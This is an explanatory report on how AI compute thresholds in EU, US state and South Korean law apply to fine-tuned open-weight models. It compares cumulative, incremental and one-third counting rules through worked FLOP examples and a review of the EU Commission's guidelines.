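# Counting Training Compute for Fine-Tuned Open Models: Cumulative and Incremental Rules

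## Training compute, legal thresholds and open-weight models

Under several laws on artificial intelligence, a developer's duties depend on how much computation went into training its model. Once the total passes a fixed number, called the compute threshold, the developer must, for example, publish safety information, report serious incidents or assess the model for dangerous abilities. The rule is fairly easy to apply when one company trains a model from scratch, but harder when someone else trains the finished model further, which anyone can do once the developer has put the model's files online.

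A ten-person company that makes hospital software might download a model trained with more computation than the highest of these thresholds, then train it further on medical text for a day, using sixty-four rented chips. The resulting model differs slightly from the original. It is above the legal threshold if the original developer's computation counts, but far below it if only the company's own day of training counts.

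### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes to train a model. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and 64 chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^21 in a day. For the hospital-software company, that second figure is an upper limit, because chips in a real training run never work at full speed the whole time.

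It is also possible to estimate the total without knowing anything about the chips. For language models of the usual design, a standard approximation is

C = 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic, so four operations more.

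If the downloaded model has one trillion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training compute is C = 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. In its day of work, the company can train the model on at most 290 million more tokens, which adds about one part in 70,000 to the original total.

The estimate is rough, and P is easy to get wrong. Many of the largest models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a fraction of the parameters, and P should then count only that fraction. Had the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its total would have been 6 × 10^24, twenty times lower, which would put it below every threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 instead of above them. A downloader therefore cannot tell from a model's total parameter count alone whether it exceeds a threshold. The number of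 training tokens matters just as much, and developers do not always publish it. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method of measurement. They did not think the details critical, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and small errors would soon make little difference. That reasoning is weaker for a developer close to a threshold than for one far above or below it.

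### Training after the first training run

Pretraining is the long initial run in which a model learns to predict text (or images or sound) from a huge and varied dataset. Historically, it has used nearly all the training compute. The resulting model is fluent but not yet very useful as an assistant, so developers fine-tune it, which means they continue training the same parameters on a smaller, more targeted set of examples.

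In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the attempts also takes compute, about two operations per parameter per token, and a model may generate many attempts for each problem. Applying the 6PD formula only to the text the model learns from therefore underestimates the total compute.

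Small modifiers often cut costs by training an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that sits beside the downloaded parameters, and leaving those parameters unchanged. In the common version, low-rank adaptation, a layer with a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of parameters gets two thin grids, one of 10,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 10,000, and the computer adds their product to the original. The modifier then trains 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million. This saves a lot of memory but only a modest amount of FLOP, because every token still has to go forward through the entire model and the error signal still has to come back. Training skips only the step that works out changes to the frozen parameters, so it takes roughly four operations per parameter per token instead of six. An adapter with 0.3 percent as many parameters as its base can therefore take two-thirds of the compute of ordinary fine-tuning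 on the same text.

The amount of compute that fine-tuning adds to a developer's total has changed over time. Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent of pretraining compute, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Those figures are best treated as historical because they date from before the leading laboratories began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

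Even for a single developer, someone has to decide which compute counts toward the total. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes compute used to improve a model before its release, such as for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They point out that the research linking compute to performance measured only pretraining, and that counting fine-tuning would require developers to recalculate the total after every round.

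### What a download makes possible

An open-weight model is one whose weights, or learned parameters, anybody can download. After downloading them, the hospital-software company can run the model without asking the developer, train it on any data, attach an adapter, and pass the result on to others, who can do the same. The company is a fine-tuner, the model it started from is the base model, and the model it produces is a derivative model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune models on the developer's own servers, where the developer can see how much training each customer does and can withdraw the service, neither of which is possible once a customer has downloaded the weights.

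The difference between open weights and open source has legal consequences in Europe. According to the European Commission's published answers on general-purpose models, certain exemptions apply only to models whose licence lets people use, modify and distribute them without monetisation, and whose developers publish the weights and information on architecture and use. A model that anyone can download under a restrictive licence may not qualify.

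### Why lawmakers use compute

Regulators use training compute as a substitute for how dangerous a model is, because no one can measure danger directly. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute increases, a pattern known as scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model can give more help to someone planning a cyberattack. It also tends to have more users who rely on it, so its failures do more harm.

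A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, so a law can impose duties before release. Testing for dangerous abilities has to wait until a model exists. Compute costs little to measure, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold is fairly hard to dodge, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will generally end up with a weaker model.

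Another reason they give is that compute is expensive, so a high threshold covers rich companies and exempts small ones. This works only if the company that has the model also paid for its training. The hospital-software company has a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but it paid for only one day on sixty-four chips.

California's legislature had similar concerns when it passed SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced models. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the legal definitions every year, considering whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

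Training compute does not measure how dangerous a model is. Some models trained with a great deal of it are harmless, and some small ones may be dangerous. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Techniques that developers apply after pretraining can also improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, and they can require far less compute than that. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute was a doubtful proxy for risk and that the thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler thought her argument lacked nuance but accepted much of it. They argued that regulators should use a threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine, and that it should not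 by itself determine what safety measures a developer has to take.

In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model lacks the abilities that the law presumes, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold. California's statute has no comparable procedure for individual models, though the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation.

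### The thresholds at the end of 2026

The 10^26 figure first entered American policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. States then adopted it, starting with California, whose law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a "frontier model" in almost the same words as California's law. Both will take effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms. South Korea's act and decree have been in effect since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea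 AI Basic Act*, a US government summary.

| Jurisdiction | Threshold (FLOP) | Status at the end of 2026 | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, general-purpose models | Above 10^23, as an indication | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| European Union, systemic-risk models | Above 10^25, as a presumption | Same dates | Notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
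| California | Above 10^26 | In force | A transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York | Above 10^26 | Starts 1 January 2027 | A transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Above 10^26 | Starts 1 January 2027 | A transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| South Korea | 10^26, with further conditions | In force, fines mostly deferred for at least a year | Risk management across the model's life and a system for handling incidents |

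The lower European threshold, 10^23, comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding. It helps to identify general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and applies to models that generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission describes 10^23 as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the 6PD formula, such a model reaches that figure after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The higher threshold is in the Act itself and identifies systemic-risk models, the most capable class, which the exemptions for open-source releases do not cover.

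All three American states have a second tier of rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. These large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In Illinois, that duty and a yearly independent audit begin only in 2028. A company of ten people would fall outside this tier, but it would still have to produce the transparency report and incident reports if the law treated it as the developer of a frontier model.

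In South Korea compute is not enough by itself. The system must also represent the state of the art and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights, and all of these conditions must hold together, according to the lawyer Andrew Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. (Eichen's article gives the threshold in operations "per second", which is a slip: it is a cumulative total.)

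### Two ways to do the sum

Applying a threshold of 10^26 requires a rule for whose operations to count. Cumulative counting adds the compute of every later modification to the base model's compute. For the hospital-software company, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 plus 1.7 × 10^21, which still rounds to 1.2 × 10^26 and exceeds every threshold in the table. Incremental counting compares only the modification's compute with the threshold. The company's 1.7 × 10^21 is about a sixtieth of the lowest threshold in the table and less than a fifty-thousandth of the highest.

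When a second party trains a model further, a legislature has to decide whether to count the first party's compute in the total. The test in the European Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute, while the American statutes add fine-tuning compute to that of the original training run, in a sentence that can be read in more than one way.

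## The possible counting rules and the cases that separate them

Cumulative and incremental counting are two of at least six candidate rules. All six use the base model's compute (B), the modification's compute (m), and the threshold (T).

- Pretraining only: B > T. Nothing after the base developer's main training run counts, whoever does it. (Strictly, B should then leave out the base developer's own fine-tuning as well.)
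- Cumulative: B + m > T.
- Incremental: m > T.
- Fixed share of the threshold: m > T/3.
- Share of the base: m > B/3.
- Mixed: if m exceeds a set share of B, compare B + m with T. Otherwise compare B alone with T.

Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pretraining. The fixed share of the threshold comes from *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a working document by the AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models. Three months later, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced this with a share of the base and kept the fixed share only for fine-tuners who cannot find out or estimate B. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the mixed rule with a share of 15 percent, their estimate of about the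 smallest addition that detectably improves a model. They also describe a fixed amount in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, a fine-tuning run would have produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million, but only if the base was already above 10^26 FLOP.

The two one-third rules give the same cutoff when the base model's compute, B, equals the threshold, T. Otherwise, the lower cutoff is one third of whichever is smaller, B or T.

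For ordinary fine-tuning, the share of the base comes down to how much text each party used. By the 6PD formula, B is 6 × P × D_B and m is 6 × P × D_m, where D_B and D_m are the two token counts. Both runs train the same P parameters, so

m / B = D_m / D_B

A fine-tuner exceeds a third of the base model's training compute by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Training an adapter takes two-thirds as much compute per token, so someone doing that would need more than half as many tokens as the original developer.

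### Coverage, responsibility and duty

The condition m > B/3 does not depend on the threshold T, so even a very small model can meet it. If a student takes a toy model trained with 10^18 FLOP and trains it with another 10^18, the added compute is well over a third of the base, but no one would call the result a frontier model. The rule therefore cannot determine whether a law covers a model. It can only help determine whether the fine-tuner should be responsible for the model.

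Debates about counting often run three questions together:

1. Does the law cover this model?
2. If so, who is responsible for it?
3. What must that person do?

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, separate the last two. Policymakers who regulate fine-tuners directly have to decide which ones are in scope, and then what to require of them, which might be testing the modified model for new dangerous abilities or only reporting incidents. Policymakers could also make the base model's developer responsible for guarding against what others may do to the model. Neither party is ideally placed, because the fine-tuner may know too little about the base model to find the risks, and the base developer cannot predict every modification.

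A law can use different counts for coverage and responsibility, as the EU's AI Act does on the European Commission's reading. The count for coverage is cumulative, so a developer who starts from existing weights must include the compute that went into them. The count for responsibility is incremental. A fine-tuner becomes the "provider" of the modified model, the Act's term for the responsible party, only if the modification makes a significant difference, and the Commission's indicator of that is m > B/3. If the base was an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only the modification and the data used in it. If the base was a systemic-risk model, the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties, starting with notifying the Commission.

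The hospital-software company's model is at twelve times the systemic-risk threshold, so the law covers the model. A third of the base model's compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company's day of training used less than 1/20,000 of that, so the company is not the provider and has none of a provider's duties. Whether the model is above the threshold therefore doesn't determine whether the company has those duties.

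### Five cases

The table applies each rule to five pairs of numbers, with the mixed rule's share set at 15 percent. "Yes" means the rule's condition is met. For the two one-third rules, that condition concerns the fine-tuner's responsibility, so a "yes" does not establish that the law covers the model.

| Case | T | B | m | Pretraining only | Cumulative | Incremental | m > T/3 | m > B/3 | Mixed |
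|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^20 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

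Case 1 is light tuning of a very large base. The base has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, like Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B. Someone tunes it on another 100 million tokens, which adds one part in 156,000 to the training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 1 percent of pretraining and about 1,400 times the compute of the tuning in this case.

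In case 1, the rules give different answers depending on whether they include B. When B is above T, cumulative counting puts the model over the threshold for every value of m, so it cannot distinguish an afternoon's tuning from a major retraining. Neither can the pretraining-only and mixed rules. Pistillo and Villalobos expect their rule to spare individuals and small organisations, because adding 15 percent to a model of 10^26 FLOP would cost over $15 million. But when B alone exceeds the threshold, leaving out m does not bring the total below it, so their rule spares small fine-tuners only if some other provision makes the base developer responsible.

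In case 2 the base is just under the threshold, and a modest modification brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just over it. Neither party's own compute reaches T, so the answer is yes only under the cumulative and mixed rules. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a single developer could exploit a law that does not add the compute of successive training runs. A company with a model below the threshold wants a stronger one. If it trains the new model from scratch, it has to comply with the law, but if it continues training the old one on general data, it can reach a similar result without complying.

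If the two parties are unrelated, case 2 also shows that a law with separate counts for coverage and responsibility can cover a model without making anyone responsible for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the combined total makes this a presumed systemic-risk model. However, the fine-tuner added only 22 percent of the base, less than the one-third that would indicate it had become the provider, and the original developer's model, at 9 × 10^24, carries no systemic-risk duties. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still find that the change was significant. The AI Office's draft addressed this gap by making the fine-tuner responsible whenever the base was below the threshold and B + m passed it, provided the fine-tuner knew B or could reasonably be expected to, since nobody would have assessed the original for systemic risk. The final guidelines do not contain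 that rule.

Case 3 reverses the proportions. The fine-tuner uses three times as much compute as the original developer, or three quarters of the 1.2 × 10^25 total. Both one-third rules give a clear yes, as do the two rules that add the developers' compute together. Incremental counting gives a no because 9 × 10^24 is 10% below the threshold, although the same company would have produced a weaker model by using that compute to train from scratch. The pretraining-only rule also gives a no, but only if the second run is labeled fine-tuning. Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same basic operations, as Pistillo and Villalobos note. If the second run used general text on this scale, many engineers would call it continued pretraining, and a regulator applying the pretraining-only rule would have to decide whether to agree.

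In case 4, the modification alone uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put a newly trained model over the threshold. Five of the six rules give a yes. The share of the base gives a no, because 1.2 × 10^25 is 30 percent of the base model's 4 × 10^25. Case 5 applies the EU's lower threshold to a fine-tuner who uses 7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 170 times less than in case 4. Here the share of the base is 35 percent, which gives a yes.

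The relative test exempts the fine-tuner in case 4, who used 170 times as much compute as the one in case 5, which looks odd. The European Commission defends a relative test on the ground that the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model. If the base model has 405 billion parameters in case 4 and 2.5 billion in case 5, each fine-tuner trains on a little under five trillion tokens, and in that sense they have made about the same modification. Whether the law should treat them alike depends on what worries the regulator. A relative measure is reasonable if the concern is how far a model has moved from the version its developer tested. If the concern is how much new ability someone has added to the most capable models, the absolute amount of compute probably matters more, and in case 4 that amount would be enough to train a systemic-risk model.

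Case 4 also falls below the one-third threshold, and case 5 above it, by less than the permitted error. The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30 percent. The fine-tuner in case 4 may therefore have used as much as 1.56 × 10^25, which is more than a third of the base model's compute, and the one in case 5 may have used as little as 4.9 × 10^22, which is less than a third.

The mixed rule agrees with cumulative counting in every row. The two differ only when B is below T, m is no more than 15 percent of B, and the sum is above T. For a threshold of 10^25, that requires a base between about 8.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. A base of 9.5 × 10^24 with 10^24 added is an example: the sum is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is under 11 percent, so the mixed rule leaves it out. At 15 percent, then, the mixed rule is cumulative counting with a small allowance just under the threshold. Raising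 the share to a third would widen the allowance, so that it started at 7.5 × 10^24, and would change the answer in case 2 to a no. (Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate their rule with a base of 1.5 × 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. Such a base would need another 8.5 × 10^25 to cross, more than five times its own compute, so the example does not show what a 15 percent addition would do.)

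### Chains of fine-tuners

So far each base has had one modifier. On public model repositories, people regularly fine-tune models that someone else has already fine-tuned. Suppose a developer releases a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Four fine-tuners who don't know one another then each build on the previous version, and each adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20 percent of the original compute.

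| Fine-tuner | Total afterwards | Own work as a share of the original | Own work as a share of the version downloaded | All modifications so far as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.2 × 10^24 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 8.4 × 10^24 | 20% | 17% | 40% |
| Third | 9.6 × 10^24 | 20% | 14% | 60% |
| Fourth | 1.08 × 10^25 | 20% | 13% | 80% |

By the end of the chain, the total is above 10^25, and the fine-tuners contributed 44 percent of it. Whether any of them passes a one-third test depends on which earlier model is the denominator and whose work counts in the numerator. If the numerator is each fine-tuner's own work, none of them passes, whether the denominator is the original base or the version they downloaded. Using the downloaded version also makes the test more lenient as the chain grows, because the denominator keeps rising. If the numerator includes all modifications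 since the original, the second fine-tuner passes at 40 percent, despite doing the same amount of work as the first.

The European Commission compares the modification with "the original model" and has no rule for chains, so one could argue for any of these readings. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning that exceeds their share "in one instance or in the aggregate". That works well for one company that splits a long run into instalments, since it controls all of them. When unrelated developers modify the model in turn, it makes each developer's legal position depend on their place in the chain and requires them to know how much compute all their predecessors used. Measuring each step only against its immediate parent can undercount. The third and fourth contributions, at 14 and 13 percent, would fall below the 15 percent share and be left out, so the final model would be recorded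 at 8.4 × 10^24 instead of 1.08 × 10^25.

A cumulative total removes the need to choose which ancestor model to count from, at least when deciding whether a model is covered, because the sum is the same in any order. It doesn't settle who is responsible when the fourth fine-tuner takes the total over the threshold by adding a ninth of the compute.

Chains can also branch and merge. Two people might each add 1.2 × 10^24 to the same base, and a third might then merge their models by averaging the weights, which takes almost no compute. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding the compute unique to each branch, which gives 8.4 × 10^24. Counting the base twice would give 1.44 × 10^25, and the merged model would pass the threshold without any further training. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind merged weights but do not mention models that share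 a base.

The count can also start from zero, as in distillation, where a developer trains a new model on an existing model's outputs without copying its weights. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the existing model from the total, and so treat the new model as having no base.

### The case for leaving fine-tuning out

Heim and Koessler give three reasons for counting only pretraining compute: scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning uses too little compute to change the total much, and measuring again after every round is impractical. Measuring every version again, and perhaps reporting and evaluating it again, would be "extremely burdensome" for each developer. It would also greatly increase the number of people under regulation, because outsiders often do the fine-tuning.

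Their scheme accounts for the risk from fine-tuning. The evaluator fine-tunes the base model before testing it, to bring out its full abilities, and repeats the evaluation periodically and when the enhanced versions amount to a new model family. The regulator chooses T with finished products in mind, and may lower it by a factor of about ten to allow for better fine-tuning methods in future. Lowering T from 10^25 to 10^24 would put the bases in cases 2 and 3 over the threshold before anyone modified them, along with every other base between 10^24 and 10^25, including those that no one ever trains further.

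The scaling-law premise concerns whether B + m is a better guide to a model's abilities than B alone. It is strongest for fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions or solve a particular type of problem, where technique and data can matter more than the amount of compute. It is much weaker for a second long run on general text, as case 3 might be, because that is close to what the scaling laws describe.

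The premise that fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining is also a matter of measurement, and it can stop being true. By 2024, fine-tuning one small robotics model had already taken about twice its pretraining compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after pretraining, and some modifications have since been larger. Their study recommends counting all compute that directly updates the final model's parameters, partly because nobody can predict how developers will divide their training. To limit paperwork, it would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total. Heim is one of the study's four authors, although it notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

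Even where the premise holds, it gives little reason to prefer one rule over the other. If m is tiny, B and B + m are almost equal, so pretraining-only and cumulative counting will agree about nearly every model.

The remaining issue is practicality, which includes both measuring compute and meeting any duties that might follow. Measurement is not hard for a fine-tuner, who can calculate m from the number of tokens used in the run. B may be harder to find, but the pretraining-only rule needs it too. The larger burden comes from the reporting and evaluation that might be required, and from the number of people who would have to do them. That objection is about fairness to fine-tuners, and it concerns who is responsible and what they must do. Counting only pretraining does not resolve it. In case 1, the base model is over the threshold with or without the tuning, so the person who tuned it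 on 100 million tokens is no better off unless the law also specifies who is responsible. A legislature that wanted to protect that person could keep m in the total and limit responsibility to those who had made a large enough change.

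## The European Union's one-third rule

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the person or company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who changes an existing model becomes the provider of a new one. Recital 97 mentions only that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models".

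The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 draw on EU product law to decide when a fine-tuner becomes a provider. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a product may count as new if someone has overhauled it to change its original performance, purpose or type. By analogy, a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

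### Applying the test

1. Find out who made the modification. The rule applies only to someone other than the original developer who is not acting on that developer's behalf. If a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, control of the weights may decide which of them is the modifier.
2. Divide the modification's compute by the original model's training compute. A result above one third indicates that the fine-tuner has become the provider of the modified model.
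3. If the fine-tuner cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, compare the modification with a fixed value. This is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) for a systemic-risk base and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary one.
4. Look at the class of the base model, which largely determines the new provider's duties.

The original developer never has to apply this test to its own work, because the Commission treats everything that developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Doubling the model's training compute therefore does not create a new model, though the developer still has to keep its documents and risk assessments up to date.

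The Commission's hardware formula estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they reach. At half their peak speed, the hospital-software company's 64 chips perform about 8.6 × 10^20 operations a day. If the company had started from an ordinary model of unknown compute, it would pass the fixed value in step 3 after five and a half weeks of continuous training. With a systemic-risk base model, it would need more than ten years to pass the corresponding value.

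A fine-tuner rarely benefits from not knowing the base model's compute, because the fixed value that then applies is normally the lowest cutoff the one-third rule could give. Training an ordinary general-purpose model normally takes at least 10^23 FLOP, and a third of that is 3.3 × 10^22. The same reasoning applies to systemic-risk models and 10^25 FLOP. The exceptions are models that the Commission places in a class despite a lower total. For a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the actual cutoff is 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the fixed value for an ordinary base. A base developer that publishes its token count can therefore spare some of its fine-tuners from becoming providers.

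### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission expects a modification on this scale to noticeably change the model's behavior in ways that regulators and companies building on it may need to know about. It also expects the fine-tuner to have used a lot of data, which makes copyright and the public data summary relevant. For base models with systemic risk, it adds that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

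The Commission chose a ratio because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission gives the same reason when responding to the objection that a lower cutoff for small models might discourage people from modifying them.

These are good reasons for using a ratio, but they don't explain why it should be a third. The Commission cites no experiment showing that models change significantly above that level but not below it. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it, and expects the number to rise as fine-tuners use more compute.

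The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more firmly than the guidelines do. Under the FAQ, fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines treat that fraction as an indicator of a significant change and require each case to be assessed individually. A fine-tuner who used 25 percent of the original compute but plainly gave the model dangerous new abilities would not become a provider under the FAQ's wording, but might under the guidelines.

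### Duties on an ordinary base

Someone who passes the one-third test on an ordinary base model has to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build the model into their products. Both need to cover only the modification. The new provider also needs a policy for complying with copyright law and has to publish a summary of only the training data used in the modification. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

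A provider that releases its model as open source does not have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and a data summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

The exemption depends on published weights and a permissive licence. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. It accepts a requirement to credit the original developer, and restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

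The ban on charging for the model also covers indirect charges. A model that is free for universities but not for businesses fails this condition, as does one available only on the provider's own website if that site carries paid advertising. Providers may sell support as long as people can use the model without buying it.

Each release has to qualify for the open-source exemption separately. An open-source licence may let the recipient distribute a derivative on closed, commercial terms. A fine-tuner who does this after exceeding the one-third threshold has to document the modification, even if the base model's developer was exempt from documenting anything.

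### Duties on a systemic-risk base

When a fine-tuner of a systemic-risk model passes the one-third cutoff, the Commission presumes that the modified model is also a systemic-risk model. The fine-tuner, as the new provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the cutoff or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse.

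The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so should not be in this class. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it. The provider cannot use safety measures to support its case, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

The open-source exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. Suppose two companies each add 40 percent to the training compute of an open base model and publish the result under a qualifying licence. The first company's base used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 8.4 × 10^24, so it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its new data. The second company's base used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it has every duty in the previous two paragraphs and must also prepare the documentation.

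### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, run its own tests on a model, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

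The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act just before the fines began. It came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text. It is best known for postponing the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends on a system's purpose. The amendment changes the Act's list of definitions only for safety components and company sizes, so the definitions of "provider" and "general-purpose AI model" stay the same. Small companies get a simpler documentation form for high-risk systems, but it would not help a fine-tuner who had become the provider of a general-purpose model.

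One change does affect general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to make a code of practice valid across the EU (Council of the EU, 2026, recitals). Providers can still show that they comply by using a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

### What changed from the April draft

The AI Office had proposed fixed cutoffs in April 2025. A fine-tuner would have taken on the ordinary duties above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the base was already a systemic-risk model, the fine-tuner would have taken on the systemic-risk duties above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each cutoff was a third of the threshold for its class of model, and the draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, not 10^23. Under the draft, the hospital-software company would have become a provider after four days of training at half speed, whatever the size of its base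 model.

The Commission raised the lower threshold because several of the small models used to set the draft figure came from academic groups and non-profit researchers, and it considered those models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This change and the move to a ratio together raised the cutoff for ordinary duties at least tenfold. For systemic-risk bases, the cutoff rose in proportion to the base's size, going from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 for a base of 4 × 10^25.

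The Commission also dropped the draft's rule for base models below 10^25. Under that rule, a fine-tuner who knew the base model's compute would have had to add it to the compute used for the modification. If the total exceeded 10^25, the fine-tuner would have had to meet all the systemic-risk duties, including a new assessment of the whole model using whatever information was available about the original. The Commission does not explain in the guidelines why it dropped the rule.

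The effect is clearest in the previous section's case, where a base of 9 × 10^24 and a modification of 2 × 10^24 total 1.1 × 10^25.

| What the fine-tuner knows | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The base's compute | Provider with systemic-risk duties, because the total exceeds 10^25 | Not a provider, because the modification is 22 percent of the base |
| Nothing, and no estimate is possible | Provider with ordinary duties, because 2 × 10^24 exceeds 3.3 × 10^21 | Provider with at least the ordinary duties, because 2 × 10^24 exceeds 3.3 × 10^22 |

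The draft imposed heavier duties on a fine-tuner who knew the base model's compute than on one who did not, while the final text imposes none on the fine-tuner who knows it. This change gives fine-tuners a better incentive to find out the figure, but it also leaves no one responsible for the systemic risks of the model in the top row.

Dropping the rule changes a fine-tuner's duties only if the base model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If the base used less, any modification that takes the total past 10^25 has to add more than a third of the base's compute. The fine-tuner then becomes the provider of a model with over 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk, so the old and new texts lead to the same duties in different ways. If the base is within the range, a modification can cross the threshold without adding a third. For a base of 9 × 10^24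 FLOP, this happens when the modification uses between 10^24 and 3 × 10^24. The range is narrow, but a developer who wanted its customers to avoid these duties could train a base model that falls within it.

### Two meanings of "training compute"

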